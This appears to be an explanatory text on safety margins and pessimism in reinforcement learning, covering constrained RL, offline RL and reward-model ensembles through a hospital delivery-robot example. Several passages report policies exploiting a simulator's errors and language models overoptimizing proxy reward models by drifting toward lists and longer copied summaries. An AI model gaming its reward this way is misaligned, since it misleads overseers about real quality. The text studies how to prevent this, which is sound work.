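The reward lost to the margin depends heavily on how safe the cautious policy is. If that policy used 19 seconds of the limit instead of 5, ξ would be only 6. The same margin of 5.2 seconds would then require using the cautious policy on 87% of shifts, and the bound on the lost reward would rise from 2.1 to 6.9 points. If ξ were smaller than κ, no mixture of the two policies would meet the tightened limit, and perhaps no other policy would either. The margin therefore can't be larger than the gap between the limit and what the safest available policy uses.

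A known safe policy also gives the robot something to run at the start of training, when it has no data, the padding is largest, and every policy may appear to break the limit. The first algorithm of Liu and colleagues runs this policy until its padded cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit (15 seconds in the example). By then, slightly different policies also have padded costs within the limit, and the algorithm can start looking for better ones. The safe policy serves much the same purpose as the earlier aircraft with good service records that Shanley used to set his factor of 1.5.

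When designers know only that a safe policy exists and roughly how far below the limit it stays, Liu and colleagues prove a weaker result. Their second algorithm can break the limit in early episodes, but the total excess stays below a fixed amount however long training continues. The guarantees for five of the six earlier methods they compare allow the total excess to keep growing, roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The sixth avoids violations but assumes that the designers already know how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state.

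### Several models instead of one

More simulator data reduces chance errors but doesn't correct for differences between the simulator and the hospital. If the simulated floor is always dry and the real one is sometimes wet, a million simulated shifts will produce a precise estimate of the wrong cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) address uncertainty about how the world responds by drawing many models that are plausible given the designers' prior knowledge. They accept a policy only if its average cost meets a tightened limit in every sampled model.

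Suppose three models predict 14, 17 and 23 seconds for a policy, and the tightened limit is 20 seconds. The algorithm rejects the policy because the third prediction exceeds the limit, even though the average is only 18. Disagreement among the models therefore acts as a second safety margin in addition to the tightening. This second margin tends to shrink as the algorithm fits the models to more data, while the tightening stays fixed.

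The tightening covers the remaining difference between reality and the closest sampled model. A looser standard of closeness requires fewer models but a larger margin. If each sampled model had a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 of them would give 95% confidence that at least one was. The margin is also proportional to the square of the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the episode's length quadruples the margin, although the largest possible cost only doubles.

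In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the limit in every episode across five repetitions. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit in both tasks. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle made of tyres, with a limit on the energy lost in collisions. The car stayed within this limit during training, while a version that used only an average estimate of the energy loss lost more energy in collisions.

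The car experiment had only three repetitions, and it used neural networks, whereas the safety proof covers a statistical model called a Gaussian process. The proof also requires a known bound on how far the designers' first model is from reality, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Even then, some good policies may remain out of reach, because the robot will never try a better set of routes if it can get to them only through unsafe ones.

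### When costs come out too low

A margin may be too small because the learning process underestimates costs. Many algorithms train a neural network, the cost critic, to predict the future cost of each action. When the policy breaks the limit, training moves it towards the actions with the lowest predicted costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lowest of several noisy predictions is usually too low, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Later predictions build on earlier ones, so the error can accumulate.

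They checked this for two established algorithms by comparing the critic's predictions with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low across the environments they tested. An algorithm's predicted costs can therefore be within a tightened limit while its true costs are above the original one.

Their method, MICE, raises the predictions instead of lowering the limit. It stores unsafe states from recent experience and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The similarity between two states is

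0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

so an identical state scores 1 and a state at a distance of 0.1 scores about 0.09. The extra cost is the square root of the sum of these scores over the nearest stored states, which the algorithm then rescales and multiplies by an adjustable weight. The weight rises when the predictions are too low and falls when they are too high. Calculating this error exactly would require the true optimal cost, which nobody knows, so the algorithm estimates it from sampled episodes.

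Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations than with existing methods, at a comparable reward. Their reserve is larger near known dangers, which a single value of κ can't achieve. But the robot has to enter unsafe states before the memory can store them, so the method adds no protection against dangers the robot hasn't encountered.

### What an average can hide

Claims of zero violation in this literature differ in what they promise.

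| Method | What stays within the limit | What the designers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, padded costs | The average cost of the policy in every episode, with high probability | A strictly safe policy |
| Liu and colleagues, shrinking margin | Nothing in any single episode, but the total excess over training is bounded | A cost below the limit that some policy achieves |
| Ding and colleagues | The average over all rounds of training | A value for ξ |
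| Bai and colleagues, 2021 method | The average cost of the final policy, averaged over possible training runs | A value for ξ and a simulator |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 method | The average over all rounds of training | A value for ξ and a bound on the approximation error |
| Vignola and colleagues | The average cost of the policy in every episode, with high probability | A model with a known error bound and a policy that is safe within it |

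An average over training rounds can hide violations by individual policies. If an algorithm alternates between policies measured at 45 seconds and 5 seconds, the average meets the 25-second limit and the measured violation is zero, although every other policy exceeds the limit by 20 seconds. The average does describe a robot that picks one of these policies at random before each shift, which the hospital could use. It gives no assurance about the last policy on its own, which a hospital would be more likely to install. The total excess in the shrinking-margin method has a similar weakness, because episodes below the limit offset those above it.

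Even a guarantee for every episode limits only the policy's average cost, not the cost of a particular shift. Suppose one policy spends 25 seconds near patients in every shift. Another spends 5 seconds near them in 95% of shifts, but in the other 5% it gets stuck beside a bed for 405 seconds. Both average 25 seconds, so the constraint doesn't distinguish between them. Adding a margin by tightening the limit to 20 seconds wouldn't either, because it would rule out both.

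Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does separate them. It is the average cost in the worst cases, for example the worst 5% of shifts. The steady policy has a CVaR of 25 seconds and the other has one of 405 seconds, so a CVaR limit of 60 seconds would reject only the second. A rule that at most 5% of shifts may exceed 60 seconds would let both pass, because it limits how many shifts exceed 60 seconds but not by how much.

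Limits on CVaR need larger margins. The worst 5% of 100 shifts is only five shifts, so if costs vary as much among bad shifts as among all shifts, the standard error is at least 4.5 times as large. A margin of 3.3 seconds would grow to about 15 seconds. Engineers have the same difficulty estimating small failure probabilities.

The bound on the performance lost by tightening doesn't carry over either. If the robot uses a 25-second policy on half its shifts and a 5-second policy on the other half, the average falls to 15 seconds, but the worst 5% of shifts stay at 25. To lower the CVaR by mixing, the hospital would have to use the cautious policy on more than 95% of shifts. It would usually do better to change what the robot does within a shift.

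A stricter alternative is to limit the cost in each state, so that the robot never comes too close to a patient. Vignola and colleagues suggest this for future work, since their guarantee limits only the expected total cost.

### Constraint tightening and the five conditions

Constraint tightening meets the first three of the five conditions for a well-set margin by construction. The cost function specifies the failure, seconds are measurable and have a true zero, and a lower cost is safer by definition. As long as the hospital measures the right thing, the designers can subtract 5.2 from 25 and know what the result means.

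The fourth condition, a record of errors, is partly met. Each visit to a state improves the estimate of its cost, and the spread in cost between visits indicates how wrong that estimate may be. No such record exists at the start of training, so the proofs rely on assumptions, such as a maximum cost per step or a bound on the error of the first model. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the calculated confidence is also wrong.

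Optimization works against the fifth condition, that the load isn't directed at the weak point, because the algorithm favours policies whose costs it has underestimated. Adding a margin at every state and action, or requiring a policy to meet the constraint in every sampled model, allows for this when the assumptions behind the proofs hold. With neural networks, designers usually have no such proof, and the underestimates that Gao and colleagues measured suggest the problem is common in practice.

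All of this depends on the cost function being right. Suppose the hospital now lets the designers choose the robot's speed, but still counts only the seconds within a metre of a patient. Each pass covers two metres of corridor. At 1 metre per second, twelve passes take 24 seconds, which is within the real limit of 25 but above the tightened limit of 19.8. At 2 metres per second, they take 12 seconds. The reward already favoured speed because more deliveries fit into a shift, and now the safety constraint favours it as well. A larger margin would favour even faster passes.

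## Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

Most of the algorithms that tighten constraints let the robot keep practising, so the robot finds out that an estimate is wrong when it acts on it. A hospital may not want a robot to practise among patients. Suppose the hospital has a year of records from porters who pushed supply carts along the same corridors. Each record contains a state, the action the porter took, the reward and the next state. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of records like this and can't collect more.

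Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to fail on this kind of data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to how these algorithms estimate an action's Q-value, the total reward that should follow from taking it in a given state. To update a Q-value, the algorithm adds the recorded reward to the Q-value of whatever action the new policy would take next. If no porter ever took that next action, the records contain nothing that determines its Q-value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this Q-value may be high only because of the random numbers training started with.

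The policy picks the actions with the highest Q-values, so it then prefers that action, which is an instance of the optimizer's curse. A robot acting in the corridors would try the action, earn less than expected and correct the estimate. Offline learning lacks this feedback, so the error stays, and later updates carry it back to the Q-values of earlier states.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

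Suppose two routes lead to the pharmacy, and each delivery earns a reward between 0 and 1 for promptness. The porters took route A 400 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and route B four times, with an average of 0.85. A rule that ranks routes by average reward chooses B.

Pessimism ranks them by a low estimate instead, usually a lower confidence bound, which is a figure that the true average exceeds with a chosen probability. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

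lower bound = average − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of records and δ is the accepted chance that the true average lies below the bound. The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. With δ at 5%, it gives:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 400 | 4 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Deduction | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Lower bound | 0.54 | 0.24 |

A pessimistic learner therefore chooses route A. It could not have chosen route B with four records, because even four perfect deliveries would give B a lower bound of only 0.39. If B's average stayed at 0.85, it would need 16 records for its lower bound to exceed A's.

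The deduction protects the hospital from the optimizer's curse. Suppose the porters also tried 20 poor routes four times each, and each route has a true average reward of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The chance that at least one of them shows a higher average than A is about 68%. Even without route B, a rule that ranks routes by their averages would therefore often pick a poor one, but the pessimistic rule never would.

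### Pessimism over many steps

A delivery takes many actions, and an overestimate at one junction affects the choices before it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the lower bound to such problems with a method called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step of an episode and works backwards. For every state and action, the algorithm

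1. estimates the reward plus the value of the next state from the records,
2. subtracts a penalty,
3. raises the result to zero if it is negative, and caps it at the most that the remaining steps could earn,
4. chooses the action with the highest result in each state and passes that value back to the step before.

The penalty has to be large enough to cover the estimation error for every state and action at once, with a probability the designers choose. Algorithms that learn by practice often add a similar quantity as an exploration bonus instead of subtracting it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the sign has to change offline because the robot can't gather the missing data, so a bonus only leads it to choose poorly supported actions with confidence. When a table can hold every state and action, the penalty in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement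 Learning with Pessimism* (2021) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records of an action in a given state. An action with no records gets the same penalty as an action with one.

Jin and colleagues prove that, when the penalties cover the errors,

loss ≤ 2 × the penalties along the best policy's path

where the loss is how much less the learned policy earns than the best one, and the right-hand side is the expected sum over an episode. The reason is easiest to see with a single step. The chosen route is worth at least its lower bound, and its lower bound is at least as high as the best route's, or the algorithm would have chosen the best route. The best route's lower bound is at most two penalties below its true value, because its estimate may be one penalty too low and the algorithm then subtracts another.

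With 22 routes, the penalties need to be about 50% larger than those in the table to cover errors in both directions for every route at once, so A's penalty rises from 0.06 to 0.09. If A is the best route, the pessimistic choice loses at most 0.18, no matter how many routes have few records. If B is the best route, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 1.84, which is uninformative because no route can earn that much.

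The guarantee depends only on how well the records cover the best policy's path. A pessimistic policy can therefore outperform the porters. If they usually took a slow route but took a fast one often enough to show that it was faster, the algorithm will choose the fast one. If the records cover the best path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

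### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records is impractical when the state includes a camera image, because no two images are the same. Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, avoids counting by changing how a neural network learns its Q-values. The network normally learns by reducing its prediction error on the records. The method adds a second quantity to be reduced:

α × (average Q-value of the actions the new policy would take − average Q-value of the recorded actions)

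where α sets the strength of the pessimism. The network lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions that the porters took.

For the choice between routes A and B alone, the result has a simple form:

Q(a) = average reward of a − α · ( p(a)/q(a) − 1 )

where p(a) is the probability that the new policy takes route a, and q(a) is the route's share of the records. Suppose the policy currently takes each route half the time, while the porters took A on 99% of trips. With α at 0.01, A's Q-value is 0.605 and B's is 0.355, so training moves the policy towards A. With α at 0.001, B keeps a Q-value of 0.80 and wins. The change comes at an α of about 0.005.

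A's Q-value of 0.605 is slightly above its recorded average, so it is not a lower bound. Kumar and colleagues claim only that the policy's average Q-value is a lower bound on its true value, provided α is large enough to cover the sampling error. Here that average is 0.48, below the 0.725 that the two recorded averages would give. The method avoids some unnecessary pessimism by not requiring a lower bound for every action.

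The penalty depends on a route's share of the records, not on how many records there are. With 40,000 records of A and 400 of B, the same α would still deduct about 0.5 from B, even though 400 deliveries are good evidence. The theory allows a smaller α as the data grow, but a person or a tuning procedure has to lower it.

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on D4RL, a collection of offline problems that mostly involve simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The method did especially well on data from more than one policy. For a one-legged hopping robot, with data from both a random and an expert policy, it scored 110.5, while the best earlier method scored 11.1. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched or slightly exceeded the best earlier methods. Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted with actual rewards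 in three tasks, and found that conservative Q-learning's predictions were too low while those of the other methods tended to be too high.

Researchers still use the penalty as a component of other methods. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) includes it in a method for training several cooperating agents on many tasks, again with an α that the designers set. Others try to reduce the pessimism. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) replace the usual one-step update with one that uses longer stretches of each recorded episode. This keeps the Q-values closer to what the people or programs behind the data earned, and they report that it consistently outperforms one-step methods on D4RL. They also prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data.

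### Penalties for an inaccurate model

Designers can also use the records to build a simulator and let the robot practise there. The simulator will be accurate in corridors the porters used and unreliable elsewhere. Without a safeguard, the policy will learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, such as a wall that the simulated robot can drive through.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward at each step:

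penalised reward = r − λ · u

where u is an estimate of the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ converts it into points. If a step earns 3 points and u is 0.5, the robot receives 2 points with λ at 2 and loses 2 points with λ at 10. If u never underestimates the error and λ is large enough, the penalised total is a lower bound on what the policy would earn in reality. The learned policy then earns at least as much as any other policy minus 2λ times that policy's accumulated u. The porters' own behaviour stays where the simulator is accurate, so its accumulated u should be small, and the learned policy should do about as well as they did or better.

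In practice, nobody has a u with that guarantee. Yu and colleagues train several neural networks, each predicting a distribution for the next state, and use the largest predicted spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also includes chance variation, such as the wait for a lift, which more records can't remove. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, the more common choice is disagreement between the networks, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

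Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, instead divide states and actions into known and unknown. Whenever the simulated robot enters the unknown part, it moves to a halt state with a large negative reward and stays there. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version treats an action as unknown if any two of the trained networks disagree about its result by more than a threshold. If the threshold is half a metre and two networks place the robot 0.9 metres apart, the simulated shift ends. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty would let the robot cross a short unfamiliar stretch and return to familiar ground.

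MOPO's results were uneven. Yu and colleagues used records of a simulated robot that had learned to run to train a policy for jumping. MOPO's policy earned about 4,017 points on average, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for the same method without the penalty. But on one set of hopping-robot data that included expert behaviour, MOPO scored only 24. A policy that imitated the data scored 112, and the method without the penalty scored 56, with wide variation between runs. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that with well-calibrated uncertainty and a well-chosen λ, MOPO should only improve on the recorded policy, but that it often fails to recover expert performance that the data contain.

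### Can optimism do as well?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether pessimism is the best rule at all. They consider a single choice between several actions, and rules that rank each action by

average + c/√n

where a negative c makes the rule pessimistic, a positive c makes it optimistic, and zero leaves the averages alone. For routes A and B, the optimistic rule turns the deductions into additions and chooses B, with 1.46 against 0.66.

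Xiao and colleagues judge each rule by its regret, the difference between the best action's true reward and the expected reward of the action the rule chooses. A minimax comparison uses only a rule's worst regret over all possible true rewards, with the numbers of records fixed. They prove that every rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of records for the action with the fewest. They also prove that every rule in the family comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, as long as the size of c, whether positive or negative, is no larger than the confidence level requires.

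In the two-route example, the optimistic rule loses 0.25 by choosing route B if B is truly worth 0.35, and the pessimistic rule loses 0.25 by choosing route A if B is truly worth 0.85. Four records can't rule out either case with much confidence, so the same lack of data limits both rules in the worst case. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) predicts that pessimism also has no major worst-case advantage in problems with many steps.

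Xiao and colleagues show that no rule does best in every case either. Any rule that performs optimally in one situation has, in some other situation, regret arbitrarily many times larger than necessary. Pessimism does well when the records cover at least one good action thoroughly. The condition for optimism is stricter, because the records must cover all the bad actions thoroughly and neglect a good one. If the records cover five of ten actions, picked at random, pessimism has the smaller regret bound with probability at least 99.6%. With two actions and one of them covered, that figure is 50%. In simulations, pessimism was best in a share of cases that approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

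They also show that pessimism does better under a criterion that divides the regret in each case by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value, even when you know which action is best. This ratio stays below a logarithmic limit under pessimism but can exceed that limit by any factor under the optimistic and neutral rules. Jin and colleagues call their method minimax optimal, but their proof also divides the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

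Whether this is the right criterion depends on who made the records. Competent porters will have used good routes often, so a rule that does well when good routes are well recorded suits the hospital. The rule would suit the hospital less if the porters had avoided the best route because of a locked door that has since been unlocked. Regret also counts a missed gain of 0.25 as equal to a loss of 0.25, but a hospital that already has a satisfactory route may care more about the loss.

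### How large should the penalty be?

Researchers who work with simulated robots can train policies with several values of λ or α, run each policy and keep the best. The hospital can't do this without running untested policies in its corridors.

MOPO's theory gives a value for λ, but that value is often useless. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point and a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. If the designers assume only that rewards are bounded, the theory sets λ at 99. An estimated error of 0.05 would then bring a penalty of about 5 points, five times the most a step can earn, so the robot would hardly leave the best-recorded paths. Yu and colleagues therefore let the user choose λ, who should raise it if u underestimates the error and lower it if u overestimates it. To tell which is the case, the user needs to know the error where there are no data.

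A confidence level is easier to interpret, and the choice between A and B may not depend much on the exact level. When A has 400 records and B has four, A beats B at any level above about 46%. But if B had 16 records with the same average, raising the level from 95% to 96% would switch the choice from B to A.

The type of bound can matter more than the confidence level. If the hospital assumed that average rewards are normally distributed and that single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% lower bounds would be 0.58 for A and 0.64 for B, and the hospital would choose B even with only four records. Hoeffding's bound is much more conservative because it allows for every distribution between 0 and 1. The hospital can't tell from four deliveries whether these assumptions are safe, much as engineers can't tell from their measurements which distribution describes the tails.

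Some methods set the penalty automatically. In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, Kumar and colleagues adjust α during training, just as constrained algorithms change the fine for breaking a limit. The designer then chooses a target instead of α. *UNIQ* (2026) adapts the degree of pessimism by conformal calibration, a family of techniques that use errors on data held back from training to set the width of an interval. This calibration is most reliable when new cases resemble the held-back ones, but a new policy may take the robot to places the porters rarely went.

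*Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the structure of the pessimism matters more than its amount. The background section of *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that many earlier methods amount to planning for a bad case among a set of plausible worlds, so a larger pessimism penalty corresponds to a wider set or one with worse worlds. The paper proposes a method without an explicit penalty. By contrast, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a separate pessimistic policy to existing methods to pick reliable actions during training, and reports that this improves them. So researchers still disagree about how much pessimism is useful, even on benchmarks where they can measure the result.

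### A harm the records do not score

Suppose route A runs past a ward, where the cart's noise wakes the patients, but the recorded scores measure only promptness. If the hospital would count the lost sleep as a loss of 0.30 per delivery, A's true value is 0.30, not 0.60. Its lower bound of 0.54 is far too high, and if the average was 0.60 throughout, the bound has been above the true value since the 17th record. More data would bring the bound closer to the incorrect 0.60, reaching 0.59 with 40,000 records.

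This doesn't contradict the proofs, because their assumptions exclude it. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the same reward function they use to judge the policy. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, and *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO does too. Yu and colleagues explain how to extend their theory to an unknown reward by treating it as part of the next state. The penalty then covers errors in predicting the recorded score, but not harms the score leaves out. Yu and colleagues mention separately that specifying a reward that matches human objectives can be difficult. Pessimism about a learned reward model has the same limitation if nobody who compared the answers noticed the harm.

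Pessimism sometimes prevents a harm that the reward doesn't measure. If the porters always walked, the records contain no fast trips, and a pessimistic algorithm will tend to avoid high speeds even though nobody stated a limit. Offline learning can sometimes succeed with wrong rewards for similar reasons. But the porters did use route A, so pessimism favours that route even though it wakes the patients.

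The mistake can also reinforce itself. If the hospital installs the policy and adds the robot's deliveries to the records, all the new records will describe route A, and route B will still have only four. B needed 16 records to be chosen when A had 400, and it would need 23 if A had 40,000.

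## Penalising reward models for their uncertainty

Suppose the hospital also wants a language model that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The model can keep writing new answers, but the human comparisons used to train its reward model are fixed, like the porters' records. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, nobody corrects it during training. The score keeps rising, while the answers improve at first and then often get worse. Training past that turning point is called overoptimization. Penalising the reward model's scores for uncertainty, as MOPO does with simulated rewards, may prevent it.

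### Measuring overoptimization

Finding the turning point takes more human judgements than most researchers can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

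They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL from the reference policy is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

Here a describes the early gains and b describes how fast they erode. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, when it picks from about 147 answers, and the score falls to 0.75 when it picks from 22,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and the formula later predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

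Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

The simplest form of the optimizer's curse can't explain why the gold score falls. If true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, half of any gain in the proxy score is real on average, as with the delivery plan whose 15-point lead shrank to 7.5. The true score therefore rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be distributed differently or that some other mechanism causes the fall. One possibility is that the proxy makes systematic errors on answers unlike those in its training data.

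The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M). They also proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, that

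gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the question at hand. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit on the gain.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M) for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and they used labels from the gold model rather than from people.

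The hospital has no gold model, so it can't watch for the peak. It needs another sign that a high score is unreliable, and the usual one is disagreement among several reward models.

### Three ways to combine reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores of its members into one:

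- the mean of the scores,
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization,
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

The mean dilutes one member's mistake but doesn't remove it. The minimum prevents overestimates as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, though it can be too cautious. The variance rule penalises uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

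Suppose ten reward models score an answer about a blood thinner. Eight give it +1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1, and the sample variance is 0.71. With λ at 0.5, the variance rule gives 0.24. If all ten models give a second answer 0.5, the first answer ranks higher under the mean rule, but the second ranks higher under the minimum and variance rules.

### One formula for the three rules

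Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but has to pay β times the KL between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

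minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q, p) }

where E_Q[r] is the average of r under Q. To find the minimum, define a distribution that shifts probability towards low rewards:

Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing p in terms of Q\* turns the adversary's total into

β · KL(Q, Q\*) − β · ln Z

Only the first term depends on Q. A KL is never negative, and this one is zero when Q equals Q\*, so the minimum is

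effective reward = −β · ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For the ten reward models, p assigns 80% probability to +1 and 20% to −1. When β is 1, the adversary raises the probability of −1 from 20% to 65%, which lowers the average reward to −0.30. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.47 for this change gives an effective reward of about 0.18.

When β is very large, changing p costs too much and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary puts everything on the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

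effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This Gaussian case is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The next table applies both versions to the ten models.

| | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exact formula | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.84 |
| Gaussian rule | 0.56 | 0.24 | −2.96 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At β = 0.1, the Gaussian rule gives −2.96, although no model scored the answer below −1. The rule gives a value below the lowest score for any β below about 0.22, because a normal distribution includes scores far lower than any in the ensemble. The exact formula can't fall below the lowest score, since the adversary can only change how much weight each score gets. At β = 1, however, the Gaussian rule is less cautious than the exact formula and gives the higher value, because it doesn't account for the dissenting scores all being on the low side.

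Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian rule for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. The exact formula also tends to give too high a value when calculated from only a few scores. The choice between the two hardly matters at large β, and neither is very reliable at small β with so few members.

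They present λ = 1/(2β) as a default that needs no tuning, because β can be the same number that sets the strength of the KL penalty on the policy. A weaker KL penalty then means a larger deduction for uncertainty, which seems sensible, since the policy is freer to reach answers the reward models have never seen. But they acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and needn't be equal. The formula also doesn't show that pessimism is right, because its caution comes from the decision to assume an adversary. A different derivation in the same paper, without an adversary, leads to +β · ln E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises uncertain scores and would give the blood thinner answer 0.81 at β = 1.

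### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Their main ensemble had five members with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same data and started from the same pretrained language model, but differed in the order of the data and in the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

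With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, scoring by the ensemble's minimum or by the variance rule showed no overoptimization, but scoring by the mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance rule both reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. An ensemble of four or five models seemed to be enough, and the variance rule worked about equally well over a range of values of λ.

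They also tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule but only by about 20% under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean had evidently found answers that some members scored too highly. The small increase under the variance rule is weaker evidence of good answers, because that rule rewards the policy for keeping the variance low. The evidence that the answers improved comes from the gold scores.

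Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons, and their results were less encouraging. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, all 25 were about equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave different answers the top score more than half the time on both tasks that used human comparisons.

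This made ensembles with different pretraining more useful. In one test, the task was to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy.

| Reward model used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

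Both ensembles in the table used the mean. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models, and the minimum was generally the worst.

In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was rarest with the differently pretrained ensembles, but it still occurred. A separate language model that was not trained on the comparison data detected more of it than the larger reward model did. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble may share its errors and so fail to detect them.

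### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues then found that a policy trained to be a helpful assistant had started to format about half of its outputs as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied more of the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The ensembles didn't prevent any of this, because their members gave high scores to the same features.

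These tests used the ensemble mean, so they don't show exactly what a variance penalty would have done. For lists, only three of the five members led to the same rate when used alone, so a penalty might have picked up some disagreement. For summary length, every member pushed in the same direction.

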